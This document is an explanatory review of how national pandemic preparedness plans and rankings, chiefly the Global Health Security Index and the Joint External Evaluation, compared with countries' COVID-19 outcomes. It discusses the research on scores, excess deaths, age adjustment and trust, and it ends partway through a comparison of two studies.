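# How National Pandemic Preparedness Plans Fared When COVID-19 Struck

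## What plans and rankings existed before COVID-19?

A pandemic plan sets out, before any outbreak, what a government will do in a pandemic, who will do it and in what order. By 2019 many governments had one, and most had written it with influenza in mind. Public health bodies had also begun to score countries on their readiness. In October 2019 the first Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) ranked 195 countries, with the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Less than five months later, on 11 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 a pandemic.

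### Why governments planned for influenza

Influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Harrington, Kackos and Webby (2021), in *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness*, explain why it keeps causing them. The virus lives in water birds and also infects pigs and poultry, and it carries its genes in eight separate segments. When two strains infect the same cell, they can swap segments, occasionally producing a strain that spreads between people who have no immunity to it.

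The United States began planning early, after a false alarm. In January 1976, a new flu strain from pigs infected an estimated 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. The government then vaccinated more than 45 million people against a pandemic that never came, and stopped when reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013, *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*). The first federal pandemic plan followed in 1978, and a 1983 revision added antiviral drugs.

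Bird flu turned pandemic planning into a worldwide activity. In 1997 the H5N1 strain passed from chickens to people in Hong Kong and killed six of the 18 patients with confirmed infections. WHO published its first planning guidelines in 1999. *Anticipation and response*, a study of Malawi's preparations, reports that WHO asked every country to write a plan after the 2003 outbreak of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a disease caused by an earlier coronavirus. H5N1 returned that same year, spread through East and Southeast Asia, and killed about 60% of the people diagnosed with it. The US government gave the states $550 million to prepare, began buying enough antivirals to treat a quarter of the population, and aimed to be able to make vaccine for everyone within six months of a pandemic's start.

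Other governments wrote plans quickly, but not all did. *Priority Setting for Pandemic Influenza* (2006) analysed 45 national plans from countries with about two-thirds of the world's population; only three came from the 59 countries the World Bank classed as low-income. Some poorer countries modelled their plans on those of rich ones, and *Major Issues and Challenges of Influenza Pandemic Preparedness in Developing Countries* (2008) cautioned that such approaches might not be feasible there. India's 2009 plan followed WHO's guide but, as *Public Health Policy and Experience of the 2009 H1N1 Influenza Pandemic* points out, had no provision for testing or revising it.

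The 2009 influenza pandemic came from pigs, not birds, and was comparatively mild in most age groups, although WHO estimates that it caused up to 575,000 deaths. Iskander and colleagues, most of them staff of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the response had shown the value of planning. But the outside committee that reviewed the response for WHO concluded in 2011 that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic". At the start of 2019, fewer than one in three countries in WHO's European Region had revised their influenza plans since the 2009 pandemic. In a survey in late 2018, WHO found that many of its member states still lacked important capacities or had not updated their plans.

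### Where SARS-CoV-2 differed from influenza

An influenza plan has some use against a coronavirus, since both viruses spread through the air and by close contact, but some of the numbers planners use were different for COVID-19.

Influenza has a shorter incubation period, the time from infection to first symptoms, than SARS-CoV-2. For influenza it averages two days, with a range of one to four, according to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* (2006). Early estimates for SARS-CoV-2 were longer and varied. *Epidemiological parameters of COVID-19 and its implication for infectivity among patients*, which drew on Chinese cases up to 11 February 2020, gave a median of 7.2 days, but the estimate rose from 4.4 days for the period before 25 January to 11.5 days after 31 January. A later review, *SARS-CoV-2 versus Influenza A Virus* (2023), gives about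 five days. Quarantine has to outlast incubation, so a quarantine just long enough for influenza would have released many people who were about to fall ill with COVID-19.

The serial interval, the average time between one patient's first symptoms and those of the person they infect, determines how fast contact tracers must work. It is two to four days for influenza and was eight to ten for SARS, which gave health officers time to find and isolate contacts. In early Chinese data, the interval for SARS-CoV-2 was 4.7 days, which gave tracers slightly more time than they would have had with influenza and far less than they had in 2003.

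Influenza was a better guide than SARS to how COVID-19 would spread without symptoms. Isolation ended SARS quickly because there were few patients, their symptoms were obvious, and they did not infect others during incubation. *COVID-19: Look to the Future, Learn from the Past* (2020) sets out these conditions and argues that COVID-19 met none of them. People with influenza become infectious about a day before they feel ill, so influenza planners already knew that they would miss some spread. But influenza patients shed most virus early in the illness, whereas in the Chinese data the infectiousness of people with COVID-19 peaked, on average, a day before the illness began. Some infected people never had symptoms. Checking travellers for fever would therefore miss many people at their most infectious.

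The medical tools differed most. Influenza planners could stockpile antivirals, but no regulator had approved a drug for a coronavirus infection when SARS-CoV-2 appeared. Manufacturers already make influenza vaccine for each year's season. According to Harrington and colleagues, changing the strain takes at least six months from conception to distribution, which planners can include in a timetable. No licensed human vaccine against any coronavirus existed to adapt, so nobody in January 2020 could have given a government a reliable date when restrictions might end. Developers took vaccine candidates from laboratory work to large-scale trials in under a year, which was a record.

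### How the scores worked

The scoring schemes are based on a treaty, the International Health Regulations, whose last rewrite before the pandemic was in 2005. It binds 196 states to build the "core capacities" needed to detect, report and contain outbreaks without needlessly disrupting trade and travel. Each state sends WHO a yearly report on those capacities, but the reports have an obvious weakness because the state's own officials assign the ratings.

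WHO created the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) to address that weakness after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. Countries volunteer, and outside experts review their capacities with national officials and score each capacity from 1 to 5. One item is whether the national laboratories can carry out at least five of ten core diagnostic tests. By mid-2020 more than a hundred countries had taken part, according to Think Global Health, an online magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations.

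The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security designed the GHS Index, and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, collected the data. According to *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019), researchers answered 140 questions about each country using only public sources, so the index did not need any government's consent. Most were yes-or-no questions, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. A few allowed more than two scores. For example, a country scored 3 if it required drug tests, background checks and psychological checks for staff with access to dangerous pathogens, and 1 if it required only one of these.

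The questions feed 34 indicators, which the researchers rescaled with the formula

$$x' = \frac{x - \min(x)}{\max(x) - \min(x)}$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values among the 195 countries. If the worst country has 2 points on an indicator and the best has 10, a country with 6 gets 0.5, or 50 on a scale of 100. On this formula a score partly records how a country stands against the others. The indicators combine into six categories, and the overall score is a weighted sum of the categories, with weights that a panel of experts chose.

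| Category | Weight | United States | United Kingdom | Average of 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the emergence or release of pathogens | 16.3% | 83.1 | 68.3 | 34.8 |
| Early detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 | 87.3 | 41.9 |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 | 91.9 | 38.4 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 59.8 | 26.4 |
| Compliance with international norms | 15.8% | 85.3 | 81.2 | 48.5 |
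| Risk environment | 12.8% | 78.2 | 74.7 | 55.0 |
| **Overall** | | **83.5** | **77.9** | **40.2** |

The United States scored 83.5, the sum of weighted parts of 13.5, 18.9, 15.3, 12.3, 13.5 and 10.0. The Netherlands, Australia and Canada each scored a little over 75. The United Kingdom had the highest score in the world for rapid response. New Zealand shared 35th place with 54.0, and Vietnam was 50th with 49.1. Only 13 countries reached the top band, above 66.6, and Cameron and colleagues' main finding was that no country was fully prepared.

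The Index relied on public documents, so a country that could run a test but did not publish the fact scored zero for it. Cameron and colleagues compared the Index with several outside measures and found that it correlated most closely with a United Nations score for online government services (0.78, against 0.44 for income per head). They attributed this to the reliance on public documents. They invited all 195 governments to check the draft results, and 16 replied, not including the American or British governments.

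Cameron and colleagues also criticised the JEE and similar assessments for measuring capacities "on paper", and meant their own index to reward capabilities that countries had tested. But the indicator for exercising response plans carries only 13.7% of the weight in the rapid response category, or about 2.6% of the total score. The second edition replaced the expert weights with neutral ones (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2021), and the GHS Index website lists 171 questions, up from the original 140.

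### Three ways to count the toll

To test a ranking against events, researchers need a measure of how badly each country fared. The simplest is the number of COVID-19 deaths a government reports, but this depends on who was tested and how officials recorded causes of death, and both vary widely. Counting deaths is also one of the capacities that the rankings assess, so a country with good laboratories and complete records will look worse than an equally stricken country without them. For this reason, Rose, Paterra and colleagues rejected reported deaths as a measure in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security (GHS) Index*.

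They used excess mortality, which is deaths from all causes minus the deaths expected in normal times. It includes COVID-19 deaths that doctors missed and deaths that occurred because hospitals were full. Its weakness is that it is sensitive to the forecast of expected deaths. If 110,000 people die in a country in a year and the forecast was 100,000, the excess is 10,000. If a slightly different method gives a forecast of 103,000, the excess falls by nearly a third. Many poorer countries do not register all deaths, so their excess is itself estimated with a model. The figure also reflects anything else that changed that year, such as a heatwave or a winter without influenza.

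Excess deaths per head also make countries with young populations look more successful, because COVID-19 killed mainly the old. Age standardisation adjusts for this by recalculating death rates as if every country had the same mix of ages. A related figure, the comparative mortality ratio, divides a country's excess deaths by the number it would have had at the age-specific death rates of a reference country. These adjustments and the choice of reference can change the order of countries considerably.

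The infection-fatality ratio is the share of all infected people who die, including those whose infections were never detected. It is lower than the case-fatality ratio, which counts only diagnosed patients and is the source of the 60% figure for H5N1. For COVID-19, estimates from around the world up to June 2021 ranged from 0.1% to 2.0%, according to *Improvements and Persisting Challenges in COVID-19 Response Compared with 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (2023). To calculate the ratio, researchers must estimate how many people caught the virus, usually from blood surveys. The ratio does not show how widely the virus spread, which is what border controls and lockdowns aim to limit. If two countries each lose 0.5% of the people infected, but the virus reaches 40% of one population and 2% of the other, the first loses 200 people per 100,000 and the second loses 10.

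### Plan, capacity and decision

Much of the argument about preparedness after 2020 does not distinguish between a country's written plan, its capacity to act and its officials' decisions. Capacity consists of laboratories, trained staff, stocks and legal powers, and officials decide when and how to use them.

Having one element of preparedness did not guarantee having the others. In 2008, 89% of the 2,332 American local health departments that answered a survey had written or updated an influenza plan in the past year, but only 49% had taken part in a full-scale drill or exercise. Cameron and colleagues found that half of all countries had some access to vaccines, drugs or similar supplies for an emergency, but 89% could not show a system for distributing them. Rose and colleagues found signs that some countries built capacities during the pandemic that they had lacked when it began.

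The United States scored high on the GHS Index but did not respond well to COVID-19. The Index's makers attributed this to the country's failure to decide to use the capacity it had. In the first months of the pandemic, the Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* acknowledged that "capacity alone is insufficient if that capacity isn't fully leveraged". Rose and colleagues, some of whom had helped build the Index, compare it to a fire safety survey. An inspector can check that the alarms work and that the building holds drills, but cannot tell in advance whether the occupants will leave when the alarm rings.

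The comparison is fair up to a point, since nobody designed the Index or the JEE to forecast deaths. But it can excuse too much, because if every bad outcome in a high-scoring country is blamed on bad decisions, no outcome can count against the score. The only way to tell a bad decision from a capacity that existed only on paper is to look at what particular governments had in stock, what they knew, and when they acted.

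## Did high preparedness scores predict fewer deaths?

If the GHS Index and the JEE measured readiness for a pandemic, countries with high scores should have lost fewer people to COVID-19. Researchers began checking this during the first wave, and most comparisons from 2020 and 2021 found either no useful relationship or more deaths in countries with higher scores.

### The first comparisons

In June 2020, an analysis in Think Global Health compared countries' preparedness scores with the COVID-19 deaths they reported in the fifty days after their first death, adjusted for age. Countries with higher JEE or GHS scores tended to have higher death rates. The same was true of scores in the GHS Index's rapid response category, where the United Kingdom ranked first. Universal health coverage, which measures access to health services, predicted deaths no better. Coverage was high in South Korea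 and Taiwan, which contained the virus, but also in Italy and the United Kingdom, which did not. Vietnam, one of the most successful countries at that point, ranked 50th on the GHS Index, 59th on the JEE and 104th on health coverage.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores on the two indices with how quickly they detected COVID-19 and how many people died. They expected high-scoring countries to find their first case sooner, and counted the days from 31 December 2019 to each country's first confirmed case, up to 20 February 2020, while every country's first case still traced back to travel from China. Neither index predicted how quickly countries found the virus. The two indices agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Their correlations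 with deaths per million were weak, at 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE, and in the wrong direction, since higher-scoring countries tended to have more deaths.

Countries with higher GHS scores still tended to have higher death rates in the autumn. Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining covid-19 performance*, found a correlation of 0.35 between the scores and cumulative death rates as of 19 October 2020. This means that about 12% of the variation in death rates was associated with the scores. That is too little to predict much about any one country, but the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance.

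Undercounting probably explains much of the association between higher scores and more reported deaths, since the countries that missed most of their COVID-19 deaths also tended to have low scores. The GHS Index's *Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a WHO estimate that six of every seven infections in Africa went undetected. Baum and colleagues found that GHS scores had no relationship with how much countries were testing in April 2020, which fits this explanation badly. But tests were scarce almost everywhere that month, and incomplete death records could produce the same bias.

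The result also depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared only the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, which differ less in wealth and record-keeping than countries worldwide. Early in the pandemic the correlation between GHS scores and death rates was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores went with lower death rates. The scores had not changed, but the pandemic had moved. The first wave hit the well-connected, high-scoring countries of western Europe hardest, and the following winter was terrible in central and eastern Europe, which had largely escaped the spring wave. A comparison made in June 2020 therefore partly reflected which countries the virus had reached first.

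Baum and colleagues accepted that the Index had failed and proposed ten reasons why. It left out geography, for instance, although island nations can close their borders. It also left out political leadership, inequality within countries, income support for people told to stay at home, and the strength of civil society. Most of these reasons are plausible, but the team chose them after seeing which countries had done well, and illustrated them with examples instead of testing them across all 195 countries.

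### An advantage that lasted eight weeks

In an early study, *Strengthening national capacities for pandemic preparedness*, Duong, King and colleagues (2021) found that higher scores were associated with fewer deaths. To compare countries at the same stage of their epidemics, they calculated weekly rates of reported cases and deaths for up to twelve weeks, starting shortly after each country's first reported case and using data up to 17 June 2020. This gave 2,310 weekly observations from 195 countries. They sorted the countries into thirds by score and adjusted for region, income, age, population and the calendar week of the first case.

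The study used the GHS Index and the yearly reports that governments send to WHO about their own capacities. It left out the JEE because more than half of the JEE values were missing. Countries that scored higher on either measure reported fewer cases and deaths per million, but only in the first eight weeks. The association faded in weeks nine to twelve. For the GHS Index, the association held only in the 175 countries with fewer than 69.4 million people, and not in the 20 largest, which include the United States and hold most of the world's population.

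Duong and colleagues suggest that laboratories, trained staff and existing procedures matter most at the start, while factors such as public trust matter more later. They also suggest that a single score may not suit a very large country whose regions differ. Both suggestions are reasonable. The finding that high scorers had an advantage is also stronger than it may appear, because under-reporting makes low-scoring countries look better than they were.

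Earlier detection could also explain this result. A country with good laboratories finds its first case when few people are infected, while a country with poor ones may not find a case until the virus has spread unnoticed for weeks. If both are tracked from their first reported case, the well-equipped country will have fewer cases over the next few weeks even if its response is no better. Its advantage will also fade as the epidemic grows, which is the pattern Duong and colleagues found. Adjusting for the calendar week does not remove this bias, because two countries that report a first case in the same week may have very different numbers of undetected cases. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that many first reported cases were probably not the true first cases.

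In the governments' reports to WHO, the capacities associated with fewer cases and deaths included trained staff and coordination, but also food safety and readiness for radiation emergencies. Neither of the last two could have done much to slow a respiratory virus. They seem more likely to reflect a generally well-run administration, and the total score may reflect the same thing.

### The Lancet study of 2022

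The most thorough study to find no link was *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022), which shared some authors with the Think Global Health article. It covered 177 countries and territories from 1 January 2020 to 30 September 2021 and was designed to avoid the main faults of the earlier comparisons.

Its estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. To correct for missed deaths, the institute adjusted each country's reported deaths by the ratio of excess deaths to reported ones. It then estimated infections from deaths, hospital patients and reported cases, using blood surveys to estimate the number of infections per death or case. Where no survey existed, it used a statistical model to estimate that ratio. The figures for countries with poor records are therefore partly predictions.

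In a three-stage analysis, Bollyky and colleagues examined infections per head and the infection-fatality ratio separately, because a country may be good at preventing infection but bad at treating it, or the reverse.

In the first, they tried to remove the influence of factors that governments cannot quickly change. For infections, they adjusted for the season, the share of people living below 100 metres, income per head, population density and a rough measure of past exposure to similar coronaviruses, based on the bat species living in each country. For the infection-fatality ratio, they adjusted for age, which was the most important factor, and for average body-mass index, smoking, air pollution, cancer, chronic lung disease, income, population density and the bat measure. They then estimated what each country's figures would have been if it had been average on all these factors.

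Age alone explained 46.7% of the variation between countries in the infection-fatality ratio, while income explained 3.1% and body-mass index 1.1%. The background factors explained much less of the variation in infections. The share of people living at low altitude explained the most, at 5.4%, followed by income at 4.2% and season at 2.1%.

The table gives the estimates in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* for seven countries, in order of 2019 GHS score. "Adjusted" means after the first stage.

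| Country | GHS score | Infections per 1,000 people | Adjusted | Deaths per 1,000 infections | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 | 328 | 545 | 7.48 | 4.55 |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 | 252 | 374 | 10.82 | 6.31 |
| South Korea | 70.2 | 18 | 28 | 2.88 | 3.24 |
| Brazil | 59.7 | 626 | 648 | 4.57 | 4.15 |
| Singapore | 58.7 | 35 | 59 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 | 1 | 3 | 4.99 | 3.61 |
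| Vietnam | 49.1 | 71 | 67 | 6.68 | 8.15 |

*Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2021) points out that Brazil ranked 22nd and Singapore 24th. Multiplying infections by the unadjusted fatality ratio gives about 2.9 deaths per 1,000 people in Brazil and fewer than 0.02 in Singapore. The big differences in the table were mostly in infections. After adjustment, an infected American was about a quarter more likely to die than an infected New Zealander, but Americans were about 180 times as likely to catch the virus.

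In the second stage, Bollyky and colleagues compared the adjusted figures with 28 indicators, one at a time. These included the overall GHS and JEE scores and their components, hospital beds, health spending, access to care, corruption, democracy, inequality and several kinds of trust. Testing 28 things creates an obvious danger. By the usual standard, researchers accept a result if chance would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time, so even if none of the 28 had any real connection with COVID-19, one or two would be expected to pass. Bollyky and colleagues therefore divided the threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction):

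$$\frac{0.05}{28} \approx 0.0018$$

The GHS Index, the JEE and their components, including those for detection and response, had no association with infections or the infection-fatality ratio that passed this test. The measures of health care capacity did not predict better results either.

The corrected threshold reduces false positives but can miss modest effects, so this negative result does not prove that preparedness did nothing. The two-stage method also weakens any real association a little, because Bollyky and colleagues adjusted the outcomes, but not the scores, for income, and GHS scores correlate with income per head at 0.44. If income were the only overlap, the method would shrink the estimated effect of preparedness by 0.44 squared, or about a fifth. That could hide a small benefit but not a large one. However, a re-analysis published in 2023 found that countries with high GHS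 scores lost fewer people, and *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) reports that the association changes direction once researchers correct for both under-reporting and age.

Bollyky and colleagues went further than "no association" and argued that countries could succeed without high scores. They named Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as low-scoring countries that had kept infections and fatality ratios low. Their own estimates support this well only for Burundi, which had 58 adjusted infections per 1,000 people. The Philippines had 351 and the Dominican Republic 411, compared with 374 in the United Kingdom. South Korea, New Zealand and Vietnam are better evidence against the ranking.

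The result also does not show that the capacities are worthless. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) note in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* that earlier studies had linked higher JEE scores to fewer deaths from communicable diseases in general. Laboratories and surveillance may do more against a local outbreak of a familiar disease than against a new virus that arrives almost everywhere at once.

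### Trust and corruption

Three of the 28 indicators were associated with infections. Countries had fewer infections if more of their people said that most people can be trusted, if more had confidence in the government, and if corruption was lower. None of the three was associated with the infection-fatality ratio. This makes sense if trust affects whether people follow advice to keep their distance or stay at home, but has little effect on hospital care.

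Trust in other people explained 16.5% of the variation in infections, more than any background factor, and trust in government explained 7.4%. Subtracting these shares and those of the background factors leaves 60.6% unexplained, but this assumes that none of the shares overlap. People who trust their neighbours probably also tend to trust their government, so the two kinds of trust together may explain less than 23.9%, the sum of their separate shares.

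Bollyky and colleagues calculated how many fewer infections there would have been if every country had had at least as much trust as Denmark, which is around the 75th percentile. If the associations were causal, the world would have had 40.3% fewer infections (uncertainty range 24.3% to 51.4%) with Danish levels of trust in other people, and 12.9% fewer (5.7% to 17.8%) with Danish levels of trust in government.

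They also tested whether the result depended on their choices. They repeated the analysis with differently scaled data, with only the 303 national and regional locations that had blood surveys, without their correction for excess deaths, with an allowance for new variants, and for the period before 15 October 2020, when there were no vaccines. The associations with trust held in nearly all of these checks.

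Establishing whether trust caused the difference is much harder. Bollyky and colleagues call their study exploratory and say it was not designed to identify causes. In *Advancing accurate metrics for future pandemic preparedness*, a commentary in the same journal, Ntoumi and Zumla (2022) praised the size of the data set but pointed out that the study had not controlled for every outside factor that could affect both trust and infections.

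Corruption and income inequality are the obvious alternative explanations for the link between trust and infections, because trust in other people tends to be low where they are high. The study tested each indicator separately, so it cannot separate the effect of trust from the effect of living in a fair and well-governed country. Inequality had no significant association with infections, which is evidence against trust being only a proxy for it. Corruption was associated with infections, so it remains a serious rival explanation. Political leadership, which Baum and colleagues had proposed as an explanation along with inequality, had no significant association either, but the study's measure of it was crude and recorded only whether the head of government had run a populist campaign.

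Geography may be another explanation. Bollyky and colleagues analyzed infection rates on a logarithmic scale, where the gap between 1 and 10 infections per 1,000 people is as large as the gap between 100 and 1,000. Countries that kept the virus out almost entirely therefore strongly influence the results. New Zealand, with an estimated 1 infection per 1,000 people, and Australia, with 9, are both high-trust societies, but they are also islands that closed their borders. The background factors did not include being an island, so some of the apparent effect of trust may be due to geography.

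The trust data also have gaps. For trust in government and for corruption, Bollyky and colleagues combined several sources into one index and statistically estimated missing values for some countries. For trust in other people, they used only the World Values Survey and the countries it covered. The survey answers date from 2017 to 2021, so some people may have answered after the pandemic began. Where they did, a good pandemic response could have raised trust rather than resulted from it.

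In the third stage, Bollyky and colleagues examined how trust might have reduced infections. They compared trust and corruption with the largest fall in people's movements, measured from smartphone data, and with the share of people who had at least one vaccine dose by the end of September 2021. They left poorer countries out of the vaccine comparison because many could not get supplies. Vaccination was higher where people trusted each other and the government more, and where there was less corruption. Movement also fell more where there was less corruption.

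The association between trust and infections already existed before October 2020, when no vaccine was available, so vaccination cannot explain it. Reduced movement could, but Bollyky and colleagues report a link between movement and corruption, not between movement and trust. People in high-trust countries may have worn masks more often or isolated themselves when ill, which phone data would not capture. Bollyky and colleagues call for further research on how trust had its effect in the first ten months. In earlier surveys during Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people who trusted the government were more likely to keep their distance and accept vaccines. These findings make a causal effect more believable, but they do not show that it was nearly as large as 40%.

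The practical advice depends on whether governments can build trust. In 2022 Bollyky and colleagues argued that governments can earn trust even during a crisis, citing Liberia, where community leaders, pastors and imams learned to visit households and find Ebola patients. Bollyky and Petersen (2024) were more cautious in *A practical agenda for incorporating trust into pandemic preparedness and response*. They wrote that building trust is slow and that countries should plan for the possibility that efforts to restore it will fail. They want planners to treat mistrust as a risk factor, to be honest with the public to preserve existing trust, and to expect polarisation and misinformation to persist into the next pandemic.

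## Why do some studies find that high scores did help?

Bollyky and colleagues (2022) found no sign that high scores had offered protection. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared GHS scores with excess deaths in 183 countries and found that higher-scoring countries had done better. Both teams took their death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), so much of the disagreement must come from how they used them.

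### Adjusting for age

Ledesma and colleagues counted excess deaths from the start of 2020 to the end of 2021. Before they adjusted for age, countries with higher GHS scores had slightly more excess deaths per head, with a correlation of 0.11, which is weak enough to be due to chance. They then replaced each country's death rate with its comparative mortality ratio (CMR):

$$\text{CMR}_c = \frac{\text{excess deaths}_c}{\sum_i u_i \times p_{c,i}}$$

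Here $u_i$ is the COVID-19 death rate of age group $i$ in a reference country, and $p_{c,i}$ is the number of people of that age in country $c$. The denominator is the number of deaths expected in country $c$. The method needs only each population's age structure, which is useful because only 22 countries had detailed data on COVID-19 deaths by age. Ledesma and colleagues chose the United States as the reference.

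To see why the adjustment matters, suppose the reference country's death rate per 1,000 people is 0.1 for those under 65 and 10 for those over 65. Suppose also that two countries have 10 million people each, but one has a much older population.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 2,000,000 (20%) | 400,000 (4%) |
| Expected deaths over 65 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Expected deaths under 65 | 800 | 960 |
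| Expected deaths in total | 20,800 | 4,960 |
| Actual excess deaths | 20,800 | 9,920 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | 208 | 99 |
| CMR | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The younger country's death rate was less than half the other country's, but twice what the reference rates predict for its population. Low-scoring countries tend to be poorer and younger, so the adjustment makes them look worse and high-scoring countries look better. In the real data, it changed the correlation between GHS scores and deaths from 0.11 to −0.39. The average comparative mortality ratio (CMR) was 1.79 worldwide and 2.85 in sub-Saharan Africa.

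Rich countries might have done better because they were rich, so Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for income per head. Each additional 5 points on the GHS Index was then associated with a 0.21 lower CMR. In the example, this would mean about 4,400 fewer deaths in the older country and 1,000 fewer in the younger one. The association was nearly the same when they used the 2019 edition of the Index instead of the 2021 edition, and slightly stronger when they adjusted for how strict each government's restrictions were.

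The choice of reference country made almost no difference, but all 22 possible reference countries are in Europe, North America and Northeast Asia. Some evidence suggests that the risk of death rises less steeply with age in poorer countries. If the younger country in the example were compared with a rate of 0.3 deaths per 1,000 people under 65, instead of 0.1, its expected deaths would rise to 6,880 and its CMR would fall from 2.0 to 1.4. The method may therefore exaggerate how badly poorer countries did, and so how much a high score helped. However, the risk could rise less steeply because younger patients died for lack of hospital care, and adjusting for it would then hide a real failure.

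### Which parts of the score mattered

Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 scores, from the overall Index down to single items, each in a separate calculation that adjusted for income. The table shows the change in CMR associated with a 5-point higher score on some of them.

| Measure | Change in CMR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
| Early detection | −0.09 | −0.19 to −0.00 |
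| Rapid response | −0.19 | −0.36 to −0.01 |
| Planning for emergencies (whole indicator) | −0.07 | −0.15 to −0.00 |
| Has a national emergency plan | −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.01 |
| Exercises its response plans | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.06 |
| Health system | −0.10 | −0.23 to 0.02 |
| Risk environment | −0.30 | −0.46 to −0.15 |
| Government effectiveness | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.10 |

Neither written national plans nor exercises were clearly linked with fewer deaths once income was taken into account. This is weak evidence against plans, because the Index records whether a country has published a plan, not whether the plan was good or officials followed it. The interval for exercises is also wide enough to allow for a large benefit. But the data do not support the paper's conclusion that a "regularly exercised response infrastructure is critical".

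Government effectiveness, or how well a government makes and carries out policy, had a much clearer link to deaths. Before the adjustment for income, its correlation with the CMR was −0.60, compared with −0.39 for the whole Index. Yet it belongs to the risk environment category, which also covers political stability, inequality and public confidence in government, and which had the smallest weight of the six categories in the 2019 edition. The Index's measures of good government in general predicted deaths better than its measures of preparation for pandemics.

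The statistical evidence for the overall score is also weaker than it looks. With 57 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for significance to 0.05/57, or about 0.0009. After adjustment for income, the p-value for the overall score is 0.0015, which is above that threshold. Of the six categories, only the risk environment meets it. The paper describes its confidence intervals as already corrected for multiple testing, and the interval for the overall score excludes zero, but the intervals are inconsistent with the p-values. The epidemiology workforce score has a lower p-value than the animal-borne disease score (0.0095 against 0.0412), yet only the interval for animal-borne diseases excludes zero.

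Three of the eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which helped create the Index. The senior author, Jennifer Nuzzo, was a lead author of the Index's first edition. The paper declares no competing interests. These connections do not make the calculations wrong, and the team published a check that badly weakened its own main result.

### Whose estimate of deaths?

Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis using excess deaths estimated by WHO and by *The Economist*, and the link between GHS scores and deaths disappeared. A score five points higher was associated with a CMR 0.07 higher on the WHO figures and 0.01 higher on *The Economist*'s, and neither differed clearly from zero. Only the risk environment score was still linked to fewer deaths.

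*Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022), the source of the IHME estimates, puts worldwide excess deaths at 18.2 million by the end of 2021, close to *The Economist*'s 18.0 million. WHO estimated about 14.8 million, and governments had reported only 5.94 million COVID-19 deaths. The estimates differ most for low-scoring countries. In countries with GHS scores below 40, IHME's figures are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Most of these countries have no reliable death records, so the estimates depend heavily on statistical models.

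Wang and colleagues collected weekly or monthly deaths from all causes for 74 countries and territories. They combined six forecasting models to estimate how many deaths each place would have had without the pandemic, and subtracted this number from the actual deaths. For places without such data, they built a model that predicted excess deaths from 15 characteristics of each country. These included how many people had antibodies to the virus and the Healthcare Access and Quality Index, a score for how good and accessible a country's health care is.

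Using modelled death estimates could build a link between preparedness and deaths into the data. More than 100 of the 183 countries that Ledesma and colleagues studied had no complete death counts, so the figures for those countries are at least partly predictions. If the model predicts more deaths where health care is poor, as one would expect, and countries with poor health care also score low on the GHS Index, then low scores will go with more deaths in those countries even if preparedness made no difference.

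The problem is limited because Wang and colleagues estimated the relationships in their model from places with real death counts, although those relationships may not hold in poorer countries, which have fewer such counts. Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME estimates and still found no benefit from high scores, so the estimates do not guarantee a favourable result. But their study first adjusted for income and many other background factors, which may have removed any link that the model had created.

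WHO's estimates are not a neutral standard either, because they also rely on a model to predict deaths where complete data were missing (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022, *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*). Ledesma and colleagues suspect that WHO and *The Economist* relied too much on the deaths that governments reported, because their CMRs correlate with reported deaths and IHME's do not. They cite a study of bodies in Zambia which found that COVID-19 deaths were ten times the reported number. This is good evidence that reported deaths are far too low in some countries, but it does not show that IHME's estimates are accurate.

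In all three sets of estimates, higher-scoring countries no longer appear to have done worse once researchers use excess deaths and adjust for age. Whether they did better depends on which estimates one accepts for countries that did not count their deaths.

### Why two studies with the same data disagree

Ledesma and colleagues found a link and Bollyky and colleagues did not. Adjustments for age and under-reporting cannot explain the difference, because both teams made them. The edition of the Index cannot explain it either, because Ledesma and colleagues got almost the same result with the 2019 and 2021 scores.

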